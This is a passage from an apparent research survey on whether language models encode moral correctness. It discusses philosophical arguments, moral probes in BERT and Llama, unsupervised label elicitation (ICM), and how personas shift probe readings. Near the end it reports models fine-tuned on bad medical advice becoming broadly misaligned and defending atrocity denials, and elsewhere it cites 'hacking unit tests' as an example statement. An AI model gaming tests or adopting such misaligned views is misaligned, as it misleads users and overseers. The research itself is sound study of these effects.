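Learning whether the act is really wrong would not help to predict the next token. The starting time of the eclipse, $F$, would help, since the corresponding quantity $I(T;\, F \mid O)$ is greater than zero.

This doesn't prove that models have no feature for moral correctness. They represent some combinations of features that have no evident use, and one of these could happen to match moral correctness. Moral correctness might also be a convenient summary of people's opinions, since a model could store one central view and how each person departs from it instead of storing every opinion in full. But the best central view for that purpose would be a typical opinion, which is correct only if people are usually right.

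Moral progress is a more serious objection. If good arguments tend to win in the end, moral correctness influences what later generations think and write. Someone in 1750 who knew that slavery was wrong might have predicted the writings of 1900 better than someone who knew only the opinions of the time. But a model trained on text from both periods has already seen what people thought before and after the change. Knowing what is morally correct would help it most in predicting future changes of opinion, and training doesn't reward those predictions because the changes are not in the training text.

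There is little direct evidence on whether models represent moral verdicts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports that the relations between its six moral themes reflect the statistics of the training text. When two themes conflicted in a dilemma, the direction for the dilemma overlapped 2.7 times as much with the directions for those themes as with those for mismatched pairs, but most of the dilemma's direction was specific to the conflict. The paper concludes that the model represents the moral tension and "not a pre-resolved judgment". This fits the asymmetry argument only loosely, since the probes detect themes and not verdicts.

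### Do moral facts explain anything?

Philosophers have long had a similar argument about people. In *Ethics and observation*, part of a 1977 book, Gilbert Harman imagines turning a corner and seeing some youths pour gasoline on a cat and set it on fire. You can see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Harman asks whether you react this way because the act really is wrong or because of a moral sense you acquired through your upbringing.

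Harman compares this with a physicist who sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber and concludes that a proton has passed through. Both observers rely on what they already believe, one about animals, pain and morality, the other about atoms and the equipment. But Harman thinks the two reactions differ in what it takes to explain them. As Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) put the argument, the best explanation of what the physicist sees includes a real proton. To explain your reaction to the cat, we need only say that you believe cruelty to animals is wrong, whether or not it actually is.

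The same reasoning applies to a probe. Suppose it classifies burning a cat as wrong. The many people condemning cruelty in the training text are enough to explain the result, just as your upbringing is enough to explain your reaction. The probe's answer is therefore not evidence of a moral fact beyond those people's opinions.

The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon disagreed with Harman. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), he held that moral facts do explain things, including why people act as they do. We often say, for instance, that a revolt broke out because a regime was unjust.

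One can defend this reply by asking what would have happened if the act had not been wrong. For burning the cat not to be wrong, something else about the scene would have to be different. If the cat had been a stuffed toy, for example, you would not have thought the act was wrong, so its wrongness does make a difference to what you think.

Someone on Harman's side can answer that the cat's pain is enough for this explanation and that the act's wrongness adds nothing to it. Someone on Sturgeon's side can reply that the wrongness consists in facts such as the pain and the lack of any good reason for causing it, much as the temperature of a gas consists in the motion of its molecules. It would then be a mistake to treat the wrongness as something separate that might add to the explanation.

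If Sturgeon is right, the asymmetry argument needs revising, because some moral facts help predict text. Suppose Tess never finds out that Maya read her diary. The wrong will not change anything Tess says, but someone who secretly reads a friend's diary may also lie to her or repeat her secrets. A model can predict the rest of the story better if it represents Maya as untrustworthy, which is at least partly a moral judgment.

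This still may not be enough for a moral probe. To predict what people write, a model has to represent things such as pain, deception and consent, and also how different people weigh them. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, might approve of a lie that spares someone pain, while a strict follower of Kant would condemn it. A model needs to represent both ways of weighing to predict both writers. One of them may be correct, but nothing in the task of predicting text indicates which.

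### What would a successful probe have found?

Even if a moral probe passed every test, philosophers would disagree about what it had detected. Such a probe would classify reading the diary, opening the letters and burning the cat as wrong, and its classifications would not change with the opinions of the character, narrator, author or audience.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. They could say that the probe had found moral correctness, but they would have to explain how the model learned it from text that people wrote. A realist who follows Sturgeon could answer that the probe detects the natural facts that make acts wrong, such as pain and betrayal. Realists would also have to rule out a moral mistake shared by nearly all the training text. A probe could repeat such a mistake with perfect consistency, and changing the opinions in the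 prompt would not expose it.

Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to some standard, such as that of a particular society. On this view, a moral probe should follow the standard of whichever group the researcher had in mind. A probe that reported Maya's opinion when the researcher wanted her society's standard would still fail. A probe that reported the majority opinion in her society might also fail, because people can misapply their own standards. For example, people in a society that condemns cruelty may not notice that one of their customs is cruel.

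Expressivists think that calling an act wrong mainly expresses an attitude such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. On this view, a probe could find a representation of disapproval, perhaps the Assistant's, but there would be no separate moral fact for it to detect. A natural candidate for that representation would be the general tendency to endorse or reject statements, which Lu, Song and Wang found in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Expressivists can still call one probe better than another. When they say that a probe is right about the cat, they express their own disapproval of burning cats and note that the probe's answer agrees with it.

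## What has been recovered when moral judgments were elicited without labels?

Researchers have several times extracted something like moral judgment from language models without training on moral labels. The earlier methods look for a direction in a model's internal representations, while a more recent one, internal coherence maximization (ICM), uses the model's answers. The results of all these methods agree fairly well with people's judgments of right and wrong, but what that agreement means depends on how each method works and whose judgments it was checked against.

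### A "moral direction" in BERT

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for a moral direction in BERT. They chose 64 verbs, such as "smile", "eat" and "murder", and put each into ten questions, such as "Should I murder?" and "Is it okay to murder?" A version of BERT adapted for comparing sentences turned each question into a vector. They averaged the vectors for each verb and ran PCA on the averages. The moral score of a new phrase is its position along the first component, rescaled so that "kill people" scores −1.

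The method uses no "Yes" and "No" texts and has no consistency requirement. It works only if the largest difference among the verbs is moral. The first component accounted for about 26 per cent of the variance.

Schramowski and colleagues compared the scores with yes/no answers from 29 students in Darmstadt and from 234 people recruited online in ten countries. The correlations were 0.78 and 0.79. The score also picked out the acceptable statement in 84 per cent of 966 pairs from ETHICS, one of which contrasts shooting at a paper target with shooting at a person. Some of the individual scores are more revealing than the averages. They all run from −1 to 1:

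| Action | BERT | Students | Online group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The two groups disagreed sharply about eating meat, yet BERT's scores correlated about equally well with both groups' answers overall. So a high correlation doesn't show whose opinion the direction matches.

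The gun scores suggest that the direction partly reflects how threatening the words are. Both groups were more accepting of having a gun for self-defence than of having one in general, but adding "to defend myself" lowered BERT's score.

The direction also depended heavily on the choice of verbs. Schramowski and colleagues took most of them from lists of strongly positive and strongly negative actions that an earlier method had produced. When they instead drew three random sets from the 1,000 most common English verbs, the correlations with people's answers were 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. A different set of chosen dos and don'ts gave almost the same direction as the original. So the direction is stable when someone selects verbs that differ mainly in being good or bad, and unreliable otherwise.

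Many of the good verbs, such as "cuddle", "relax" and "cheer", are pleasant rather than virtuous. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), which applied the method to other languages, describes the verbs simply as having positive or negative connotations. The method's results correlated well with people's answers only in models trained to represent sentences by their meaning. Such training can give a sentence and its translation similar representations, and *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* (2022) questions whether this is desirable when norms differ between cultures. A direction in such a model might blend the opinions of several societies.

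*Value Entanglement* (2026), a later paper, bears on whether a "moral direction" is really moral. It reports that some models mix up moral value with grammatical and economic value, and it tests whether pleasantness could be the cause. For grammar, the average correlation was 0.37 when sentences varied in morality and 0.18 when they varied in pleasantness alone. Pleasantness therefore doesn't fully explain the mix-up in those models, which are much newer than BERT.

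*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* found that its probes for six moral themes had different but related directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, against 0.013 for comparable non-moral topics. This is evidence against a single moral direction, although the probes detect themes rather than verdicts. The paper also leaves open whether what the directions share is moral or just emotional.

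Schramowski and colleagues describe the scores as reflecting the unknown group of people who wrote the training text. They never said that they had found moral correctness, and they warn that language models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong".

### Naming the concept in the prompt

*Representation Engineering* (2023) describes a similar search in Meta's Llama 2 chat models. The researchers prompted the model to consider the amount of some concept, such as utility, in a scenario, and ended the prompt just before the model would give the amount. They recorded the last token's activation, took differences between the activations for pairs of scenarios, and ran PCA on the differences. They used labels only to choose the layer and to decide which end of the first component meant "more".

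On scenarios from ETHICS, this method had an accuracy of 81.0 per cent for comparisons of pleasantness, which the researchers call utility, and 85.0 per cent for everyday moral judgments. Accuracy on utility was much lower when the prompt contained only the scenarios. Naming the concept gives the model guidance about what to compute that CCS doesn't have, but it doesn't specify whose idea of morality to use.

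For utility, the researchers also tested whether the model uses each method's direction. They added each direction to the activations while the model continued unfinished scenarios, and used a sentiment classifier to check whether the continuations became more positive. They then removed each direction and measured how much accuracy fell. The directions from PCA and k-means did well on both tests. Logistic regression with labels gave the most accurate direction, but adding it barely changed the model's text, so an accurate direction is not always one that the model uses.

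These tests suit utility because a sentiment classifier measures something close to pleasantness. They would not show that a direction for morality captured more than pleasantness. A separate detector for immoral inclinations had a problem like BERT's. It activated when a model considered threatening children with a gun, but also when the words "use the gun" appeared in harmless text.

### How ICM chooses labels

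*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced ICM, which assigns "True" or "False" to every statement in a dataset, using the probabilities that a model gives to those two words. ICM is not a probe and doesn't use activations.

The search starts with a few statements, usually eight, that have random labels. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a statement, which may or may not have a label already.
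2. It puts the other labelled statements into the prompt as examples and takes whichever label the model finds more likely.
3. It looks for contradictions and repairs them.
4. It calculates a score for the new set of labels and decides whether to keep the change.

The main part of the score is mutual predictability. For each statement $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the model gives the probability of that label when all the other labelled statements are in the prompt. ICM adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

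$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $D$ is the whole labelled set, and $D \setminus (x_i, y_i)$ is that set without statement $i$. For four labels, the sum is $4 \ln 0.9 \approx -0.4$ if the model gives each a probability of 0.9, and $4 \ln 0.5 \approx -2.8$ if it can only guess. Labels score well when they appear to follow one rule that the model can learn from the examples.

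Giving every statement the same label would also be easy to predict. ICM therefore subtracts the number of contradictions, $\mathcal{I}(D)$:

$$U(D) = \alpha\, \mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

What counts as a contradiction depends on the task. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The weight $\alpha$ is usually 50, which makes the penalty for contradictions very mild. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so a contradiction lowers the score by 2 points, about as much as reducing the probability of one label from 0.9 to 0.865. This may be why Wen and colleagues still found many contradictions after maximising the score, and added the repair step. When two labels conflict, ICM tries every consistent combination and keeps the highest-scoring one.

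ICM always keeps a change that raises the score. It keeps a change that lowers the score with probability $\exp(\Delta/T)$, where $\Delta$ is the (negative) change in the score and $T$ is a temperature that falls over time. This lets the search escape from poor early choices. With the standard settings, $T$ starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 by the thousandth step. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61 per cent chance of being kept at the start and a 2 per cent chance at the thousandth step.

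ICM also avoids a problem with CCS, which doesn't identify which end of its direction means "wrong". ICM uses the words "True" and "False", whose meanings the model has already learned. Wen and colleagues give the example of "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Labelling both statements "False" would be just as consistent as labelling both "True", but the model assigns "True" a higher probability.

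ICM did much better than CCS. On TruthfulQA, Llama models that learned from ICM's labels were 90.9 per cent accurate, compared with 92.0 per cent for models that learned from correct labels and 63.0 per cent for the best CCS probe. On judgments of which answer was more helpful and harmless, accuracy was 68.0 per cent with ICM's labels, 65.5 per cent with labels from individual people and 53.0 per cent with CCS. The comparison with CCS is uneven because a linear probe has far less capacity than a whole language model.

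ICM also needs the concept to be salient to the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues created pairs of poems and labeled the one that mentioned the sun as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, since the model doesn't associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem. A correct moral view that hardly anyone had expressed might be just as hard to find.

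### ICM on moral benchmarks

Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether moral judgments are salient enough for ICM to elicit them without labels, using base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B.

The first test of ICM used 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million moral judgments by crowd workers. One item is the claim that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. ICM's labels matched at least 81 per cent of the reference labels with every model. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B was only slightly better than chance, and the 70B model was right about 75 per cent of the time. The chatbot versions of the models did better than the base models but worse than ICM, even with many labelled examples in the prompt.

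The gains on ETHICS depended on the type of question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the approximate accuracies were:

| Type of question | Without examples | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality | 65% | 86% |
| Duties and justice | 58% | 80% |
| Utilitarian comparisons | 52% | 60% |

Mistral 7B improved from 67 to 96 per cent on everyday morality but only from 49 to 60 per cent on the utilitarian items. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The items may also have little mutual predictability to exploit. One item compares a child giggling during a game of hide-and-seek with the game tiring him out enough to nap without whining. Knowing which of these is more pleasant does little to help a model judge the next pair.

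Alizadeh and colleagues then tested for social bias. They combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, such as refugees, Buddhists and tall people, which gave 8,094 claims. They counted an error when a model denied that a group has one of the rights. The base models made errors in 11.97 per cent of cases, the chatbots in 9.85 per cent and ICM in 4.1 per cent.

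This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the correct label depends only on the right, not the group. Once the prompt includes examples in which tall people and Buddhists have a right, the easiest label to predict is that refugees have it too. ICM rewards this uniformity directly, whereas the other models judged each claim without examples. Some "errors" may also be accurate descriptions, since the claim that people from a certain country have the right to leave it could be legally false. All the models did better when the claims stated what rights people *should* have.

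Alizadeh and colleagues used ICM to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's responses during further training. ICM labelled 4,000 of about 199,000 examples. They trained a first reward model on these, used it to label the rest, and trained the final reward model on the full set. The final model's judgments matched 71.3 to 75.4 per cent of the reference labels, close to the rate for a reward model trained on human labels. A chatbot trained with it won 71.7 per cent of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised reward model. ICM's labels are evidently good enough for practical use, but labels that reflected a popular but mistaken moral view would be just as usable.

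### A moral concept or a shared opinion?

As with probes, high accuracy on these benchmarks may reflect general approval. Alizadeh and colleagues describe Norm Bank as a record of its participants' views, not a standard for what people ought to think. ETHICS excludes ambiguous scenarios, and its creators often required four out of five raters to agree. This makes the benchmark cleaner but removes the questions on which people differ. The two benchmarks aren't independent, since Norm Bank includes material from ETHICS. None of these experiments added a character with a different opinion, so the results don't rule out that ICM would follow such a character's opinion.

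*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives a reason to think that ICM finds common opinion. It argues that methods such as ICM succeed when the pretrained model's expectations approximate the process that generated the data well. For a moral benchmark, that process is people giving their opinions, which a model can predict whether or not those opinions are right.

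### Why Alice's outlook could score just as well

Farquhar and colleagues object that too many features satisfy simple consistency conditions, and Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer. It excludes many of these features, because labels that depend on something the model can't infer from the examples are hard to predict from one another. But a person's moral opinions are often easy to predict from one another, so mutual predictability doesn't exclude them.

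As a simplified example, suppose a model assigns a probability of 999 in 1,000 that the labels for 100 moral statements follow a popular outlook, and 1 in 1,000 that they follow Alice's. The two outlooks agree on 80 statements and disagree on 20. Under either outlook, each label matches the outlook's verdict with probability 0.95.

If all the labels follow Alice, the model can identify her outlook from the examples. Each disputed label multiplies the odds of her outlook over the popular one by $0.95/0.05 = 19$. Three such labels are enough to overcome the initial odds against it, because $19^3 = 6{,}859$. When the model predicts any one label, the others include at least 19 disputed labels, so it gives Alice's outlook a probability very close to 1.

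| Labels | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|
| All follow the popular outlook | −5.1 |
| All follow Alice's outlook | −5.1 |
| Disputed labels split equally between the two | −34.7 |

The score penalizes mixing the outlooks but doesn't favor either one. The low initial probability of Alice's outlook hardly matters, since ICM evaluates each label with all the others already given. If ICM used the joint probability of all the labels, which is how the theoretical paper defines coherence, the popular outlook would score higher by $\ln 999 \approx 6.9$ because the model assigns it a higher probability, regardless of whether it is correct.

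The search would usually end with the popular outlook even though the final scores are equal. Eight random labels will rarely include enough that favor Alice on disputed statements, so the model will label the next statements in the popular way, and then the remaining ones too. This changes if the text makes her outlook likely from the start, for instance by mentioning it in every item.

Mahbub and colleagues showed that changing the expected outlook works with real groups, not only with US political parties. When ICM labelled the examples for each of 13 countries, the model predicted the country's most common survey answer to new questions 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71.2 per cent when the labels came from the surveys. The predictability of the labels contributed to this success separately from their accuracy. When the researchers made the labels less coherent but equally accurate,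 performance on the country and party questions fell by about eight points.

The same algorithm thus produced Democratic opinions for Democrats and Republican opinions for Republicans, even though the two often contradict each other. The method worked less well for groups whose views the model had learned less well. Labels for Nigeria brought no significant improvement until the researchers supplied four survey answers, which raised accuracy by over 30 points. Evidently, an outlook must be familiar to the model as well as coherent for ICM to recover it. But Mahbub and colleagues asked for each group's opinions, so their results don't show that ICM would return a character's opinion when the question is what is right.

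Some evidence suggests that ICM cannot settle on just any set of labels. When Wen and colleagues started it on TruthfulQA with only wrong labels, the final accuracy fell only moderately because the search corrected many of them. But a few wrong answers about unrelated misconceptions may not form an outlook that a model can recognise and extend. A stronger test would start with eight labels from one character's consistent moral outlook. If ICM repeatedly returned to the labels it finds from random starts, that would count against the idea that it can settle on any coherent outlook. Researchers could also calculate the score for the character's complete set of labels. If it were much lower than the score for the usual labels, the tie in the table would not hold for real models.

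Neither result would show whether the search was following moral correctness or popular opinion, because either could lead it back to the same labels. Telling them apart would require ICM to disagree with the majority where the majority was wrong. Suppose ICM labeled slavery as wrong using a model trained only on text from before 1800, written mostly by people who accepted slavery. Majority opinion could not explain that label, but the writings of early abolitionists still could.

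## Do moral directions move when the model takes on a character's point of view?

None of the ICM experiments on moral benchmarks changed the model's point of view. Several studies of probes have done this, by telling a model to answer as a partisan or a historical figure, or by placing it in the middle of a role-play. Nearly all of them used supervised probes, which the researchers trained on labelled statements and then applied unchanged after the point of view shifted. These experiments can show whether an opinion changes the score a probe gives to a moral statement, but not which feature an unsupervised search would find, because the labels determined the feature during training.

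When a model adopts a character, a statement's activation can move along a fixed direction, so the same probe gives it a new score. The direction that best separates right from wrong can instead rotate, so an old probe no longer measures what it did. Both change the old probe's output, and distinguishing them usually requires training a second probe while the model is in character.

### Partisan readings of the same action

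Kozlowski and colleagues trained their moral probes on everyday actions, such as lying about being sick to get out of a shift, with no persona in the prompt. They then instructed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to respond as either a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and applied the same probes to 300 actions on 30 disputed topics, including abortion, gun ownership and labor unions. They expected liberals to endorse half of these actions and conservatives the other half, but they treat these expectations, which came from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, as hypotheses.

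They used three kinds of probe, in case one of them had learned some incidental difference in wording:

- a logistic regression on all 4,096 entries of the activation
- a logistic regression on eight features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once
- a probe built from the model's representations of hand-picked words, such as "ethical" and "fair" on one side and "wicked" and "unjust" on the other, which learned only how much each word should count

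All three probes classified about 99 per cent of the held-out everyday actions correctly, and their accuracy stayed high under both personas. However, their outputs on the disputed actions changed with the persona. For conservative stances, the median probability of "acceptable" ranged across the probes from 3 to 21 per cent under the liberal persona and from 67 to 97 per cent under the conservative one. The probes' weights were the same under both personas, so the difference must have come from the activations.

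Liberal stances moved the other way, with the conservative persona pushing them towards "unacceptable". The liberal persona had little room to raise them further because the probes already put nearly all of them on the acceptable side without a persona. The change depended on whether the persona would endorse the action, which rules out the explanation that a persona simply adds the same amount to every score.

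Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the test on seven more models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using the linear and word-based probes. Every statistically significant difference in moral readings between the two personas was in the expected direction. The difference was close to zero in the early layers and appeared about 40 to 50 per cent of the way through each model.

The directions changed too, at least relative to one another. For each persona, the researchers rebuilt a liberal-to-conservative scale and a bad-to-good scale, and placed 9,493 common words on both. Without a persona, words' positions on the two scales were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Words nearer to "good" were also nearer to "liberal" under the liberal persona (a correlation of 0.75) and nearer to "conservative" under the conservative persona (0.79). Such changes resembled the differences between two much simpler word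 models, one trained on about 69 million tokens of liberal text and the other on as much conservative text. A one-sentence instruction seems to give the model associations like those it would have learned by reading only one side.

### What the 99 per cent leaves open

The high accuracy on everyday actions doesn't establish that personas affect only disputed moral questions. Liberals and conservatives both disapprove of lying to a supervisor, so a probe that tracked the persona's opinion perfectly would score just as well on these items as a probe that ignored it. Distinguishing the two would require a persona that disagrees with the labels about something ordinary, such as a proud con artist who approves of cheating an elderly customer, and Kozlowski and colleagues used no such persona.

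Even in the baseline, which has no system prompt, Llama tends to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones, and the probes' readings lean the same way. If post-training selects one persona, as the persona selection model holds, then the readings taken "without a persona" come from the Assistant persona.

Kozlowski and colleagues took their readings at the last token of the prompt, just before the model replied, and the prompt told the model to reply as a partisan. The probes may therefore have detected the verdict the model was about to give. Varma raised the same possibility about Alice. Llama's answers are consistent with this explanation. Even as a conservative, Llama rarely denied climate change, and the truth probes likewise rated many conservative factual claims as untrue under the conservative persona.

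Personas change what models answer. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) gave 15 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard survey of moral attitudes, while they played various personas. Models differed more than tenfold in how consistent their answers were within one persona, but far less in how much their answers varied between personas. So personas influence moral answers in many models, not just Llama, and a probe that detects the upcoming answer would pick up that influence in many of them.

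These probes also differ from CCS in that they scored single actions instead of contrast pairs. With contrast pairs, a persona's influence would matter only if it differed between the two answers.

### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used a set-up closer to CCS. They completed each yes/no question with both answers, as in a contrast pair, and took their readings from the model Gemma 3 27B at the answer token. They used labels to train a logistic regression that separated right answers from wrong ones, and summarised its performance with a margin:

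$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\, s(q_i, a_i^+) - s(q_i, a_i^-) \,\right]$$

Here $s$ is the probe's score before the sigmoid, $a_i^+$ is the correct answer to question $q_i$, whether that is "Yes" or "No", and $a_i^-$ is the incorrect one. If the probe gives the correct answer 3 and the incorrect one −3, the question adds 6 to the margin. If the scores swap, it adds −6. Anything a conversation adds equally to both scores cancels, so a negative margin means that the correct and incorrect answers have switched order along the direction.

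In the simplest test, a user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, including one that places all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. By the end of this short exchange, the margin on held-out factual questions had become negative. Lampinen and colleagues trained a second probe on ethics questions, and its margin also reversed. They saw the same reversals in Qwen3 14B, but less cleanly, because that model answered only 73 to 78 per cent of the ethics questions correctly to begin with.

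This is the most direct evidence that a moral reading can reverse within contrast pairs, but the reversal didn't reflect anyone's moral opinion. Nobody in the conversation thinks that cruelty is right; the model is playing a game that calls for wrong answers. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that their probes had learned something like "the answer the model should give here", which usually matches the correct answer because developers train models to answer correctly. An ethics probe with this flaw would follow a character's opinion whenever the prompt called for that character's answers, but might not otherwise.

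### Role-play and stories

Lampinen and colleagues then retrained the factual probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to use a direction that the game had little effect on. They did not do this for ethics and followed only factuality from this point on, so it is unknown how the ethics reading would have behaved in the role-plays.

The researchers replayed two role-play scripts as if Gemma had written them. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious. In the other, it began with the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. Margins on general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but margins on questions about the conversation's topic turned negative, despite the opposite-day training. A final exchange in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras partly undid this reversal. When two copies of a model argued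 about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing.

Gemma's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and hardly visible in the 4-billion-parameter one, so it doesn't seem to go away as models get larger.

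Stories had much less effect than the conversations. In these tests, the user asked for a story and the model's reply contained one. The factual readings barely changed after a story about a civilisation living inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after one about a language model that becomes conscious.

This difference matters for characters such as Maya, whom the model reads about in an anecdote but isn't asked to play. On this evidence, her opinion should move a reading less than an instruction to answer as Maya would. The Alice experiments suggest otherwise, since Alice's opinion dominated Chinchilla's activations even though nobody asked the model to play her. But Alice gave her view on the question the probe was scoring, while the stories about the sun and the conscious model only depicted a world in which the answers would be different. Maya's view of the diary is more like Alice's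 opinion than like those stories.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried CCS, which gives the only unsupervised result in this group of studies. They ran it 100 times on the general questions and kept the 70 probes that were at least 90 per cent accurate on held-out questions of the same kind, with no conversation in the prompt. After the long conversations, these probes were often at or below chance on the topic of the role-play, much like the supervised probes, but they were also often below chance on the general questions, which the supervised probes were not.

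CCS directions thus seem more fragile than supervised ones when the context changes. However, CCS found its direction on prompts without the conversations, so the result only concerns what happens to a direction after it has been found. CCS might have found a different direction if the prompts had already contained the role-play. The questions were also factual rather than moral.

A probe's reading can shift even when the model isn't playing a character. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed related sentences before a statement and found that these often changed its truth reading when they should not have affected whether it was true.

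### Historical figures who get the facts wrong

Experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues suggest the opposite. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, such as Darwin and Marie Curie, and five character types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected falsehoods the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Since both groups are false, a truth probe that ignores the character's opinion should treat them alike.

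A detailed system prompt made the model identify itself as the character every time. It also lowered the truth probe's scores for every kind of statement. At one layer, the average score fell by 1.88 for falsehoods the character would have rejected, by 1.61 for truths the character would have accepted, and by 0.91 for falsehoods the character would have believed. The character's opinion therefore affected the scores, but the falsehoods it would have believed still scored about as low as other falsehoods and far below truths.

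Some of this effect may not have come from the particular character. In a version without a system prompt, Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model 32 biographical questions and answers about the character, and the gap between believed and rejected falsehoods grew by 0.88. Facts about the other characters produced a gap of 0.67, and unrelated facts from Wikipedia produced one of about 0.35.

Raw scores like these are hard to compare between models, because fine-tuning can shift or stretch the whole scale. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore rescale them. Let $m_F$ be a model's average score for a set of known falsehoods and $m_T$ its average for known truths. The calibrated score of a statement with raw score $s$ is

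$$z = \frac{s - m_F}{m_T - m_F}$$

A typical falsehood has a calibrated score of 0 and a typical truth has 1. The *calibrated lift* is the score after the model takes on the character minus the score before. Suppose the raw scores of known falsehoods average −4 and those of known truths average 4, both before and after. If the raw score of the statement about the aether rises from −3.2 to −2.8, its calibrated score rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The lift is 0.05, so the statement has moved 5 per cent of the distance from false to true.

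Fine-tuning Llama on 300 answers in character also produced a lift of 0.05. Two other kinds of training had larger effects. The first, open character training, teaches a model a written account of the character's outlook and then trains it on its own reflections in that role. The second trains a model on bad medical advice, a narrow kind of training that can lead to broad bad behavior, known as emergent misalignment.

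| Training | False statements tested | Calibrated lift on Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | The character's beliefs | 0.05 |
| Open character training | The character's beliefs | 0.12 |
| Bad medical advice | Denials of atrocities and praise for those responsible | 0.28 |

The middle figure isn't quite comparable with the others, because the same number appears elsewhere in the paper as the amount by which the character's beliefs rose *above* matched falsehoods. At a later layer, that difference was 0.20 for open character training and slightly negative for training on answers in character, so the two methods still rank in the same order.

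The models' behavior partly matches these readings. When a user challenged the character's false beliefs, the model trained on answers in character defended 14 per cent of them, and the model given open character training defended 62 per cent. The misaligned model defended 56 per cent of false claims on a wider range of subjects. Playing a character can therefore affect a model's representation of truth after deeper training, though prompts and light training barely affected it.

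Deeper training also rotated the truth direction. On Llama, probes trained before and after the model was trained on bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.58, compared with about 0.97 for training on answers in character. To check whether this rotation could have produced the lift, Sturgeon and colleagues applied the original probe to the misaligned model. The lift was larger with the original probe, so the false statements had moved along the original direction.

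### Truth and endorsement on separate directions

In another result closely relevant to moral probes, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish falsehoods a character would have believed from those the character would have rejected, with 95.2 per cent accuracy. Its cosine similarity with the truth probe was −0.003. The activations therefore contained information about which claims the character would endorse, but along a separate direction from the truth probe's. The probe may have used other cues as well, since a superseded theory tends to sound more plausible than an invented claim.

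If moral opinions worked like this, a character's verdict could change completely while the moral reading stayed the same. None of these studies has measured the corresponding angle for moral opinions.

Sturgeon and colleagues did include some moral statements, though only in the tests on emergent misalignment. They scored them with the truth probe, treating a claim such as "Torturing animals for entertainment is morally acceptable" as false. These are the calibrated lifts:

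| Subject of the false statements | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of historical atrocities | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Basic wrongs, such as torture for entertainment | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Endorsement of violence | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Betrayal of friends and partners | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Simple facts, such as capital cities | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

Training that made the models behave badly changed a truth probe's readings on basic moral claims less than its readings on historical claims. If moral readings were easier to change than factual ones, the reverse would be more likely. But a truth probe may not measure moral claims well, and the experiment involved no historical character.

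### Does the assistant's voice overlap with morality?

A persona changes how a model writes as well as what it approves of, and a moral probe might respond to the writing. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for a direction in OLMo-3-7B that represents the assistant's voice, by taking the difference between the average activations for texts in that voice and for matched texts in a neutral voice. A linear probe detected the assistant's voice with about 94 per cent accuracy.

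This direction was nearly perpendicular to the directions for moral foundations such as care and loyalty, with a mean absolute cosine of 0.076 in the base model and 0.085 in the chat model. By that measure, voice and morality are only weakly related.

A second measure gave a different answer. Reblitz-Richardson also built a three-dimensional moral subspace from three datasets: short stories about everyday conduct, fables, and items from ETHICS. Each dataset supplied one direction, the average difference between its moral texts and neutral ones. The overlap between the voice direction and this subspace is

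$$\sqrt{c_1^2 + c_2^2 + c_3^2}$$

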